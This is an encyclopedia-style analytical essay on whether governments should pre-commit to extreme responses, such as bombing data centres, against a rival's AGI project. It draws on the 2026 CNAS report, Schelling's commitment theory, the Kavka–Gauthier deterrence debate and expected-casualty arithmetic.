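# Pre-committed extreme responses to a rival's dangerous AI capability, and whether they can be ruled out

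## What a pre-committed extreme response is

A pre-committed extreme response is a government's decision, made in advance, to answer a rival's dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) project with measures that risk many deaths or a war between major powers. Bombing the rival's data centres is the usual example. "Pre-committed" means that the government has also created some penalty or obstacle that makes it harder to back out. Strategists have argued about such plans since at least 2023. In 2026 the argument reached the general press through a report that recommended something much milder.

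### The CNAS report and its headlines

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who is deputy director of its Indo-Pacific Security Program. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Stokes assumes, without predicting it, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and works through the choices Washington and Beijing would face in four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. Most of his nine recommendations are conventional, such as opening diplomatic channels with China and tracking the inputs to AGI. The controversial one is that the government run a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might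 intervene to stop China from developing AGI".

RAND, an American policy research organisation, already runs exercises of this kind in a series called Day After AGI. According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis for US security and a sign of a future transformed by AI, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through its implications. RAND models the sessions on the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. Participants recommend a response but make no commitments.

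Stokes does discuss attacks in the body of the report, where he considers what a "laggard state" could do about a rival that is ahead. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he writes that it could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", through physical infiltration or cyberattack. "Cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation," he adds, because states already accept them, up to a point, as falling below the threshold of war, according to a paraphrase in a Bulgarian news report, Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* ("Obama adviser"). The last option is a kinetic attack, with missiles or bombs, which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". Stokes notes that conventional munitions could be enough, but that bombing "would cross a major threshold".

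TechRadar's headline turned this into an instruction and attributed it to Stokes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the news site Futurism, used a more careful headline but summed up the idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". Both articles said that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, which he does not. By 4 September the misreading had reached the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), has an AI-written summary and refers to critics who call "the recommendation" reckless. There is no recommendation to strike, and the proposal could not be the think tank's own, because CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy and attributes the views in its publications to their authors alone.

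Still, the headlines had some basis. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes went beyond a seminar game and said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, said that striking data centres because of how China might one day use them would be "the height of recklessness". *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, condemned the report and complained that mainstream American media had mostly ignored it.

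### Holding an option, planning it, declaring it, being bound by it

Much of the quarrel over Stokes's report comes from running together several things that a government can do with an extreme measure.

A government can have the means to respond without having planned to use them. The United States has aircraft and missiles that can destroy a large building in another country, whether or not anyone has thought about data centres. A government goes further when it makes a plan, with officials choosing targets, estimating losses and working out what evidence would justify an order. Most plans are never carried out, and the rival need not know about them. A government that declares its intention tells the rival where the red line is (a stated threshold whose crossing is supposed to trigger the response) and what will follow. It may still back down if the rival crosses the line, though its reputation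 would suffer somewhat.

A government pre-commits in the full sense only when it binds itself, by making it difficult or damaging to back down. A legislature could require the president to respond, for instance, or a president could give commanders standing orders to act without asking again. A public declaration can also become binding if a leader stakes enough on it, so the difference between declaring and binding is a matter of degree.

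On this scale, Stokes recommends planning. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, involves at least declaring. The steps need not come in order. A government can bluff by declaring a response it has never planned. It can also bind itself in secret, but then it gives up its freedom without deterring anyone.

An objection to one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. Someone who thinks it mad to promise an air strike on China may find it sensible for officials in Washington to work out how badly such a strike would go. But planning is also dangerous because a rival that hears of a plan may take it for a declaration, as the Chinese editorial illustrates.

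### What such a response would be meant to stop

Strategists worry less about AGI itself than about superintelligence, which might follow it and would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One route to superintelligence is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and build successors that build better successors in turn. It is an open question whether progress would speed up in this way. If it did, a lead of a few months could grow very quickly, because the leader's AI researchers would multiply and improve while the follower's researchers stayed human. The pressure to act early comes from this possibility, since a government that waits until a rival has superintelligence may act too late.

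Data centres attract interest because AI depends on large amounts of hardware. Developers train a frontier (leading-edge) model by running many thousands of specialised chips in parallel for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they have to sit close together or on very fast connections, in buildings that can draw as much power as a city. Running many copies of the finished model also takes many chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US GDP, and that the world total will be almost $1 trillion. Installations on that scale are hard to hide and cannot be moved. The trained model, however, consists of files, and anyone who gets the files has the model.

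Fear of two outcomes leads people to consider force. The first is that the rival succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, describes how a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly develop new "superweapons" and perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, examines how that might work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. The one country left with a working arsenal could then demand tribute or annex territory. A lead large enough for one state to dominate all others, including nuclear-armed ones, is called a decisive strategic advantage.

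A rival that reached AGI first might still be unable to dominate other states. The Lawfare article itself leaves this open because nuclear arsenals might turn out to be quite resistant. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks adversaries could likely harden their nuclear systems enough to keep the ability to hit back. Stokes argues more generally that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that it might sometimes fail.

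In the other outcome the rival builds a powerful system and then loses control of it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the advocates of MAIM as saying that either outcome threatens survival, and Stokes counts large-scale misalignment (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) or loss of control among the ways AGI could shift the balance of power. Most of this literature discusses both fears, but they do not justify the same policy. Fear of domination is a reason to stop only the rival, while fear of a system that nobody controls applies just as much to a government's own laboratories. Bombing a rival's data centres while racing ahead at home would do little to reduce the risk of losing control.

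The United States was ahead of China in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, put the American lead at a matter of months, and Wildeford had described China as about six months behind over 2022 to 2025. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a roundup of its experts' work, American export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power. Some have narrowed the gap by adversarial distillation, gaining unauthorised access to American models and extracting their capabilities. Washington has also loosened the controls by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. It is unclear whether Beijing has the same goal as the United States. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming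 a higher priority for Beijing but is not the fixed goal it is in Silicon Valley. He writes that China might need a "surprise technological breakthrough" to get there first. By the 2026 standings, China is therefore the "laggard state" in his analysis, and the data centres that a worried rival would want to stop are mostly American.

### Prevention, preemption, retaliation and enforcement

A strike on a data centre can be any of four quite different acts, depending on when it comes and why.

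A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre months before a training run there could produce AGI, that would be prevention, and so would any military action "to stop China from developing AGI", in the words of Stokes's recommendation. A preemptive attack hits a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack. Suppose that American intelligence learns that an AI system in that data centre will direct a drone assault on US missile silos within hours, and the United States destroys the building first. Retaliation comes after the harm: the same building, but this time the system inside has already blacked out half of California. Enforcement presupposes a rule. Several states agree to limit the size of training runs, one of them secretly builds a data centre that breaks the limit, and the others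 destroy it. (The 2023 article in which the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky called for willingness to bomb rogue data centres belongs here, because he had an international ban in mind.)

In practice, people say "preemptive" when they mean preventive. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall warned that the temptation of "preemptive war" may grow, and complained of calls from Silicon Valley to solve the AGI problem with kinetic strikes. A December 2025 CNAS commentary lists "military preemption" among the proposals for ensuring that nobody can build AGI. The Global Times editorial accuses Stokes of floating a "preemptive strike". All three refer to attacks on a rival that has not yet acquired the capability, let alone decided to use it. Calling such attacks preemptive makes them sound more justified, because a preemptive attack answers one that is imminent.

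The scheme fits Stokes's third phase badly, because the rival already has AGI but has attacked nobody and shows no sign of doing so. A strike then would be too late to prevent AGI, and it would not count as preemption because no attack appears imminent. The attacker would probably say that it was preventing superintelligence or domination instead, and that argument has no obvious limit.

### The range of responses

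A worried government has many options short of bombing. It can negotiate, spy, or restrict the sale of chips, as the United States already does. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, though he concedes that for decades American intelligence has not organised itself to gather technological secrets. Theft looks easier for China. Wildeford judges that China very likely could steal a current American model if it wanted to.

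Sabotage comes next, ranging from covert operations that degrade a rival's training runs to physical damage that disables its AI infrastructure. Beall also lists assassinating leading AI scientists among the steps nations might take. Open missile and bomb attacks are more extreme, followed by general war, possibly nuclear. Iran has already attacked data centres, striking Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so during a conflict with the United States that was already under way, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

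Strategists call a ranking like this an escalation ladder. A response is extreme if it risks many deaths or a war between major powers. That depends on more than the weapon used, so "extreme" doesn't correspond to a particular rung. Stealing a model is not extreme, and a cyberattack that quietly spoils a training run probably isn't either, but one that cuts the power to a region full of hospitals may be. Firing missiles at the territory of a nuclear-armed state is extreme whatever they hit. The attacker's own view of how far it has escalated is only a partial guide, because the other side decides how to respond.

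A government could bind itself to any of these measures, but it would have little reason to do so for the mild ones, since few leaders would need binding to carry out espionage. A leader would badly want to back out of the most extreme measures when it was time to carry them out, and a rival knows this.

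## Why bind oneself in advance?

A threat deters only if the rival believes it, and threats to bomb a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe. Suppose an American president announces that the United States will bomb any Chinese data centre that is about to produce AGI. Officials in Beijing can work out that if they cross her line, she must either accept a Chinese AGI or start a war that might turn nuclear. If the war looks worse to her, she will probably hold off, so they keep building. This is true even if she was sincere when she made the threat, because she has to decide later, when the threat has already failed and only the danger of carrying it out remains. Pre-commitment is meant to change that later decision.

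### The power to bind oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling uses the word "threat" for a declaration that one will do what one would plainly prefer not to do if the time came. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". According to his reminiscence *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a book he had not read, the founding work of game theory (the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose).

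Committing to a threat of this sort benefits the person making it, even though carrying it out would not, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Schelling lists several ways to commit. A government can stake its reputation, sign a treaty, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the other consequences. He thinks defence treaties between strong and weak countries serve partly to rid the strong country of "an embarrassing freedom of choice". Each of these methods leaves the other side with what lawyers call the last clear chance, the last opportunity to prevent an accident. A driver who sees that another car is going too fast to stop has to give way.

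Schelling applied the argument to Cold War policy in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wrote that nobody doubted the United States would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that it would fight for France. As a first approximation, others believe a government will defend its own territory even if it says nothing, but it has to work to make its other threats believable. In one of his examples, Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been so difficult that he had no choice but to defend the island, and the United States had little choice but to help him. If the United States and its partners make joint threats over AI, one of them could similarly bind the others by binding itself.

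Leaders sometimes try to get the same effect by talking. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling doubted that the American government should rely on rituals like this. But he noted that President Kennedy did something similar during the Cuban missile crisis by promising a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere. The promise was hard to reconcile with Kennedy's own policy of proportionate responses. Schelling still found it not entirely incredible, because announcing such a policy probably made the reaction somewhat more likely.

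Vagueness weakens a commitment. Once the rival has acted, both governments will want to avoid a war, so they will be glad to agree that nobody has quite crossed the line. Schelling therefore recommends tying a threat to visible actions, even ones that are harmless in themselves, and leaving as little as possible to judgement. This advice is hard to follow for a threat about AGI, because there is no agreed test for AGI.

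### A game with numbers

A small game with invented payoffs makes the logic easier to check. The rival moves first and either stops its project or builds. If it builds, the defender either accepts the result or strikes. Both sides know all the payoffs, and each tries to maximize its own. Each pair of payoffs lists the rival's first.

| | No commitment | Backing down costs the defender 6 more | Defender's payoff from striking is −8 |
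|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stops | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rival builds, defender accepts | 10, −10 | 10, −16 | 10, −10 |
| Rival builds, defender strikes | −5, −15 | −5, −15 | −5, −8 |
| What happens | Rival builds | Rival stops | Rival stops |

Without a commitment, a defender facing a finished project accepts it, because accepting has a payoff of −10 and striking has a payoff of −15. The rival foresees this and builds, since building gives it 10 and not building gives it 0. The defender ends up at −10 no matter how often it has threatened to strike.

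Now suppose the defender makes backing down worse for itself by 6, perhaps by having the president stake her political career on the threat. Backing down would leave the defender at −16 and striking at −15, so it would strike. The rival now gets −5 if it continues and 0 if it stops, so it stops. The defender never incurs the extra loss of 6, and its result improves by 10 because it made one of its own options worse.

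A weak commitment is worse than none here. If it lowers the defender's payoff from backing down by only 4, the defender still accepts (−14 is better than −15), the rival still builds, and the defender ends up 4 worse off. The rival also has to notice the commitment. If it puts the probability of a strike at *p*, its expected payoff from building is 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 10 − 15*p*, which is negative only when *p* is more than two thirds. A rival that sees a 50% chance of a strike will therefore build, and a defender that really has bound itself will then strike and end up at −15.

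In the last column, the defender's payoff from striking is −8. It would rather strike than accept, so the rival stops and no commitment is needed. Schelling suggests calling this a warning. The defender only has to convince the rival that this preference is real, which can be difficult but doesn't require it to give up any options. Much of the disagreement about extreme responses is about which column describes the world. People who think a rival's superintelligence would leave their country defenceless will prefer war to acceptance, but those who expect a painful economic disadvantage won't, so they would need a commitment to make the threat credible.

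### Leaving something to chance

A leader who would never order a strike might still take steps that could escalate beyond his control. Schelling calls this the threat that leaves something to chance. If one of two people in a boat threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows, the threat won't work. But if he starts rocking the boat, the other may well row, because the boat could now capsize without anyone deciding to tip it.

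In its purest form, the threat is a device that spins a roulette wheel once a day and starts a total war if it lands on the wrong number. The owner shows the rival that he cannot switch it off until the rival complies. Schelling thought crises between great powers already work a little like this. Forces are on alert, officials decide hurriedly on partial information, and each government can misread the other's commitments. He compared brinkmanship to standing on a steepening slope, roped to one's adversary, where either may slip.

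If the rival defies such a threat by mistake, or because it can no longer control its own people, a defender that threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war still has a 95% chance of avoiding one. But so small a chance deters a rival only if the disaster would be enormous. In the game, a rival facing those odds expects 0.95 × 10 from building, minus a twentieth of its loss from the disaster, so it stops only if that loss would exceed 190. The loss of a data centre counts for only 5. A nuclear war might be bad enough, but the defender would suffer it too.

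Threats are also harder to use when the rival has already begun. A government that wants to keep a rival from starting something can set a tripwire and wait. Schelling argued that to make a rival stop, a government often has to begin inflicting the punishment, or running the shared risk, and continue until the rival gives in. Companies in the United States and China are already training frontier models, so a demand that they halt would fall into this second category, and the danger would accumulate until they complied.

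### Commitment by machine

A machine would remove the hesitating leader from the decision. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His imaginary Doomsday Machine could destroy all human life, and a computer connected to a network of sensors would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn used the idea to show what goes wrong when people judge a deterrent only by how well it deters. The machine would be frightening, relatively cheap and almost certain to respond, but it would kill far too many people and nobody could call it off. *The Art of Commitment* mentions less outlandish proposals from the same decade, in which French commentators suggested legal arrangements to put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control.

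The Soviet Union built a partial version of this, the Perimeter system, which entered service around 1985 and which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Most public knowledge of it comes from Bruce Blair, an American nuclear command specialist who described it in 1993, and from former Soviet officers and designers. Their accounts agree on the central element, a set of command rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. They also describe a small crew in a deep bunker. The General Staff would activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed, the crew could launch the command rockets.

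It is unclear whether Perimeter could ever fire without a human decision. The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders cannot check this or find out how much engineers have changed it.

Moscow also kept Perimeter secret for years, so during that time it cannot have deterred anyone who didn't know about it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, gave a different reason for building it. He said that leaders who felt sure they could retaliate would be able to wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. If he was right, Perimeter was partly a protection against a mistaken launch.

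Mistakes are the main risk of binding oneself tightly. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, noted hints, some from Khrushchev, that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on radar. Suppose the committed defender's arrangement in the game has a 5 percent chance of firing even though the rival has stopped. The expected loss is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 for the defender and 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 for the rival. The defender still does far better at −0.75 than at the −10 it would get with no commitment, and the rival still prefers stopping.

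The calculation looks worse over a longer period. At 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one misfire reaches 40 percent after ten years, which makes the expected loss about 6. In the twenty-second year it passes 10, the loss the defender was trying to avoid. The figure of 15 may also be too low, since it is the loss from striking a rival that has crossed the line, and bombing one that has complied could be much worse. If that loss were 200, a single 5 percent risk would cancel the whole gain. For the defender that would strike anyway, at −8, such a device would only add an expected loss of 0.4.

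Schelling considered how reliable a threat should be if making it more reliable also makes it more likely to misfire, as a watchdog that is quicker to bite intruders may also bite more passers-by. He found that the best threat is just reliable enough to deter. In the game, that means an arrangement that responds slightly more than two thirds of the time. If misfires fall in proportion to reliability, the defender's expected loss from them is about 0.5 instead of 0.75. The reduction is small, though, and it depends on the rival judging the odds almost exactly.

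### Can a rational leader mean it?

A leader who could simply resolve to strike and mean it would not need any of these mechanisms. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether a rational person can do that.

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by truly intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably see through a bluff. The nation knows that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people. Kavka argued that forming the intention would be right even though acting on it would be wrong. He also argued that a rational and good leader could not form it, because rationally intending to do something requires reasons for doing it, and this leader sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. If he promised himself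 that he would retaliate, he would only be trying to form the intention. He could instead hand the job to people known to be eager for revenge or to an automatic machine, or he could deliberately turn himself into someone who would retaliate.

Kavka later posed the problem without nuclear weapons. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money arrives in the morning, and the person keeps it whether or not they drink. But someone who knows this has no reason to drink once the money is in the bank, and so cannot sincerely intend to at midnight. The person's son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests hiring a hitman to kill his parent if the toxin goes undrunk, but the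 contract forbids such arrangements. Kavka concludes that people can't intend something just because intending it would benefit them, just as they can't believe whatever they would like to believe.

Governments have no such contract. They are free to take the son's advice, and the toxin puzzle helps explain why they would need to.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. In his 1984 paper *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, he held that if forming a deterrent intention is the best policy, then carrying it out is also rational, even when the threat has failed. Suppose the defender in the game has resolved to strike, with no penalty for backing down, and the rival builds anyway. Gauthier would have the defender strike and take −15 although −10 is available, because the strike belongs to a policy that it was rational to adopt. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that his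 calculation made sense only if some pre-commitment guaranteed that the threat would be carried out, which his argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

David Lewis answered Gauthier in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He saw no contradiction in approving of the intention and condemning the act, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, and each has to be judged on its merits. On Gauthier's behalf, he considered the objection that forming a real intention may require giving oneself a desire to act on it, so that retaliating would satisfy a desire. He replied that retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire didn't fit with everything else the person wanted. He also said that the puzzle had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence his country practised, and that bringing it into public debate did "nothing but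 mischief".

Gauthier (1994) says in *Assure and Threaten* that his argument sometimes departs significantly from his earlier work. According to MacIntosh (2022), the later theory still holds that it is rational to keep an assurance that one will cooperate, but no longer holds that it is rational to carry out a threat to retaliate.

Lewis's view fits governments better. The person who has to order the strike decides after the threat has failed. She may have been elected after the threat was made, and may never have formed the intention to carry it out. A rival shouldn't assume she will feel bound by her predecessor's resolve, so that resolve needs support from something that will still be in place when she decides.

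### How long a preventive threat lasts

Kavka's nation would retaliate after it had lost almost everything, whereas a preventive attack comes before the harm and may still prevent it. This matters for the dispute because Lewis and Gauthier agreed that the paradox disappears when carrying out the threat would serve a real purpose. A government that could still stop a dangerous project by bombing it would have an ordinary reason to do so, which it would weigh against the harm a war would do.

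That reason lasts only until the rival deploys the system. Suppose the 15 in the game is entirely the defender's loss from the war, and that a strike in time prevents a separate loss of 10. Once the rival has deployed the system and copied it to other places, a strike no longer prevents that loss, so a defender that strikes suffers both and ends up at −25. A penalty of 6 for backing down will no longer make it strike, since accepting leaves it at −16. The defender that was willing to strike at −8 without any commitment now faces −18 if it strikes and −10 if it doesn't, so it holds back too. The penalty would have to exceed 15 to keep the committed defender's threat credible, and carrying out the threat would be pure revenge, as in Kavka's case.

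If the rival expects to finish before anyone notices, the threat gives it no reason to stop and a strong reason to work faster and in secret. Schelling observed that the best defence against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before anyone makes the threat.

Prevention also makes errors more likely. A government that plans to retaliate can wait for evidence that an attack has happened, but one that plans to prevent has to act on a forecast of what a project will produce, which is harder to verify than a nuclear explosion. MAIM also requires a government to act before the project succeeds. The 5 percent in the game could easily be too low for a response triggered by an estimate of how close a laboratory is to AGI.

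### Commitment races

The rival can also bind itself. Suppose its leaders have invested so much national pride in AGI that they would get −6 by stopping. They would get −5 by building and being bombed, so they build even if they are certain of a strike. A defender that learns of this before binding itself should stay unbound and accept −10 by not striking. If the defender binds itself first, and the rival hears of it before staking its pride, the rival should stop. Each side therefore wants to bind itself first. If both bind themselves before either hears about the other, the rival builds and the defender strikes, leaving the rival with −5 and the defender with −15.

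Schelling saw both the advantage of committing first and the risk of a collision, and he thought fear of a collision would discourage people from committing. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is less reassuring. It considers agents, including future AI systems, that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in whenever that is its best remaining option, even if someone else's earlier malice is the reason its options are bad. Anyone dealing with it therefore has a reason to make irrevocable demands early. The danger is that agents will commit before they have thought about what they are committing to.

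Governments and their voters care about how they ended up with only bad options, and they sometimes refuse to yield to a threat just because it is a threat. This willingness to refuse reduces the reward for committing first, but it makes the outcome worse when someone commits anyway.

A waiting period might help. Each side would announce its commitment, see what the other had announced, and only then decide whether to make its own final. But the two sides might then race over what to announce. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, argued that artificial superintelligence could easily escape this problem, though its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. For governments, a more obvious weakness is that a state will not want to wait if it fears a rival is weeks from deploying a dangerous system.

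## The argument that a drastic response saves lives

The usual argument for a government committing itself to an attack is that the attack would save lives. Bombing a data centre might kill a few hundred people and might even start a war, but an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. According to the casualty-minimisation argument, a drastic act is right because it leads to fewer expected deaths than holding back. Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome, summed over all outcomes.

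### From premises to a formula

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. If nobody stops the rival, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that kills *D* people.
2. An attack removes a share *s* of that chance.
3. The attack kills *c* people directly, and there is a chance *q* that it starts a wider war that kills *W* people.
4. No milder measure would do as well.
5. Every death counts equally, whoever dies and whoever causes it, and a government should choose whatever leads to the fewest.

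On these premises, a government should attack if

*p* · *s* · *D* > *c* + *q* · *W*.

The left side is the expected number of deaths the attack would prevent, and the right side is the expected number it would cause. Strictly, *q* should be the extra chance of war from attacking, because leaving the rival alone might also lead to war. And *p* has to allow for the chance that the rival was not building anything dangerous.

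Suppose that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and that the attack would remove a tenth of the risk. Suppose also that the attack has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that kills 500 million, and that so few people die in the attack that *c* is negligible. The right side is 0.05 × 500 million, or 25 million expected deaths. The left side is *p* × 0.1 × 8 billion, or *p* × 800 million. The two sides are equal when *p* is 25/800, about 3 percent. Anyone who thinks *p* is higher than that should favour the attack.

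Much of the argument's appeal comes from this result. A 3 percent chance of catastrophe doesn't sound extreme, and the example already includes a serious risk of one of the worst wars in history. But the result depends heavily on *s* and *q*. The table gives the break-even value of *p* for other values of *s* and *q*, with *D* and *W* unchanged.

| | Attack removes 1% of the risk | Attack removes 10% | Attack removes 50% |
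|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of war | 6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5% chance of war | 31% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50% chance of war | Never worth it | 31% | 6% |

In the bottom left cell, *p* would have to be above 100 percent. The catastrophe in this example kills sixteen times as many people as the war, so the break-even *p* is always one sixteenth of *q*/*s*. An analyst who is ten times too optimistic about either *q* or *s* will get the break-even point wrong by a factor of ten.

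The number of people the war would kill, *W*, matters just as much. Climate scientists estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, most of them through famine. If *W* is 5 billion, attacking in the original example breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 31 percent. If *W* is 500 million, as in the original example, someone who is certain of catastrophe should attack even if war is also certain, because removing a tenth of the risk would save 800 million expected lives.

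### Why the share removed may be small or negative

*s* is easy to overestimate if it is mistaken for the chance that the bombs hit the building. Destroying the building may only delay the project. Another developer may also cause the same catastrophe a little later, in which case the attack has removed almost none of the risk.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, makes a similar point about partial measures. He argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research today would slightly delay everyone's death, rather than reduce casualties by 5 percent. He is discussing violence by individuals, which he rejects, but the same reasoning applies to a government that bombs one laboratory and leaves the others running. On his view, an air strike saves lives only if it protects a ban that already covers everyone else. The *s* in the formula can then be large, because the whole ban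 might collapse if one country got away with breaking it.

An attack can also make *s* negative. The rival may restart the project underground, drop its safety testing to make up for lost time, and stop talking to foreign scientists. Critics of Yudkowsky's original proposal expected an ultimatum alone to have much the same effect, partly because the threatened country might hope that AI could defend it. If the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent and the attack raises it by a tenth, to 11 percent, that adds 80 million expected deaths to the 25 million from the possible war.

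When *s* is below zero, no value of *p* can justify the attack, and a higher *p* makes the attack worse. The people who most fear the rival's project then have the strongest reason to leave it alone, so fear of the project is not sufficient reason to bomb it.

### Stimson's defence of Hiroshima

The best-known argument of this kind is Henry Stimson's. He had been Secretary of War when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and he defended the decision in Harper's Magazine in February 1947. American commanders had been planning to invade the Japanese island of Kyushu in November 1945 and the main island, Honshu, the following spring. Stimson wrote that he had been told to expect "over a million casualties, to American forces alone", and he thought Japan would suffer many more. He called the bombings "our least abhorrent choice".

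Casualties include the wounded, but President Truman later wrote of half a million American lives. In a 1986 article, the historian Barton Bernstein called that figure a postwar myth. The highest estimate he found from military planners in June 1945, before the bombings, was about 46,000 American dead. Other historians have answered him. D. M. Giangreco, for example, showed that a memorandum by the former president Herbert Hoover with much higher figures had reached Truman that summer, though army staff thought them too high.

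If invasion was the only alternative, Stimson could still be right that the bombings saved lives, even if Bernstein's figure is correct. The bombings killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people, far more than 46,000, but an invasion would have killed a great many Japanese as well, and people were dying every week in the parts of Asia that Japan still occupied.

An invasion may not have been the only alternative to the atomic bombings. The United States could have told Japan earlier that it might keep its emperor, waited to see what happened when the Soviet Union entered the war, or continued the blockade. Historians still disagree about whether any of these would have brought a surrender as quickly, and the blockade would have starved people. Stimson had advised Truman in July 1945 to mention the possibility of a constitutional monarchy. In his memoirs, he conceded that the United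 States might have prolonged the war by taking so long to make its position clear.

The fourth premise often goes unstated in this way, and leaving it out can reverse the result. Suppose that some milder measure, such as negotiation or a cut in chip supplies, would remove a share *s*′ of the risk without killing anyone. The attack should get credit only for what it adds, so the condition becomes

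*p* · (*s* − *s*′) · *D* > *c* + *q* · *W*.

If the attack removes 10 percent of the risk and the milder measure removes 8 percent, the break-even *p* rises from 3 percent to about 16 percent. If the milder measure removes at least as much risk as the attack, the attack is never worth it.

Critics of Yudkowsky's article argued that this is especially likely to matter for AI. A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over a data centre would be willing to take many other steps first, such as imposing sanctions, cutting the offender off from chips and the internet, and spending billions or trillions of dollars on making AI safe. The danger would also be smaller, because people would be taking precautions.

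Defenders of drastic plans can reply that a government would attack only after everything else had failed. That is a reasonable answer for an attack ordered in a crisis, but the condition is harder to build into a commitment made years ahead, when the government does not know which alternatives will be available. If it leaves itself free to try them all first, the rival may expect it to keep trying them until the rival's AI project is finished.

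### Russell's threat against the Soviet Union

Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the Soviet Union to get them too, and he thought a war between two nuclear powers would be far worse than one in which only one side had the bomb. He wanted a world authority to control the weapons. When Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, he argued for heavy pressure on the Soviet government, backed if necessary by the threat of war. In a letter of May 1948 he accepted that the Soviet Union might overrun and devastate western Europe, but still thought the war would be "worth while". Newspapers reported that autumn that he had told an audience at Westminster School that the West should fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

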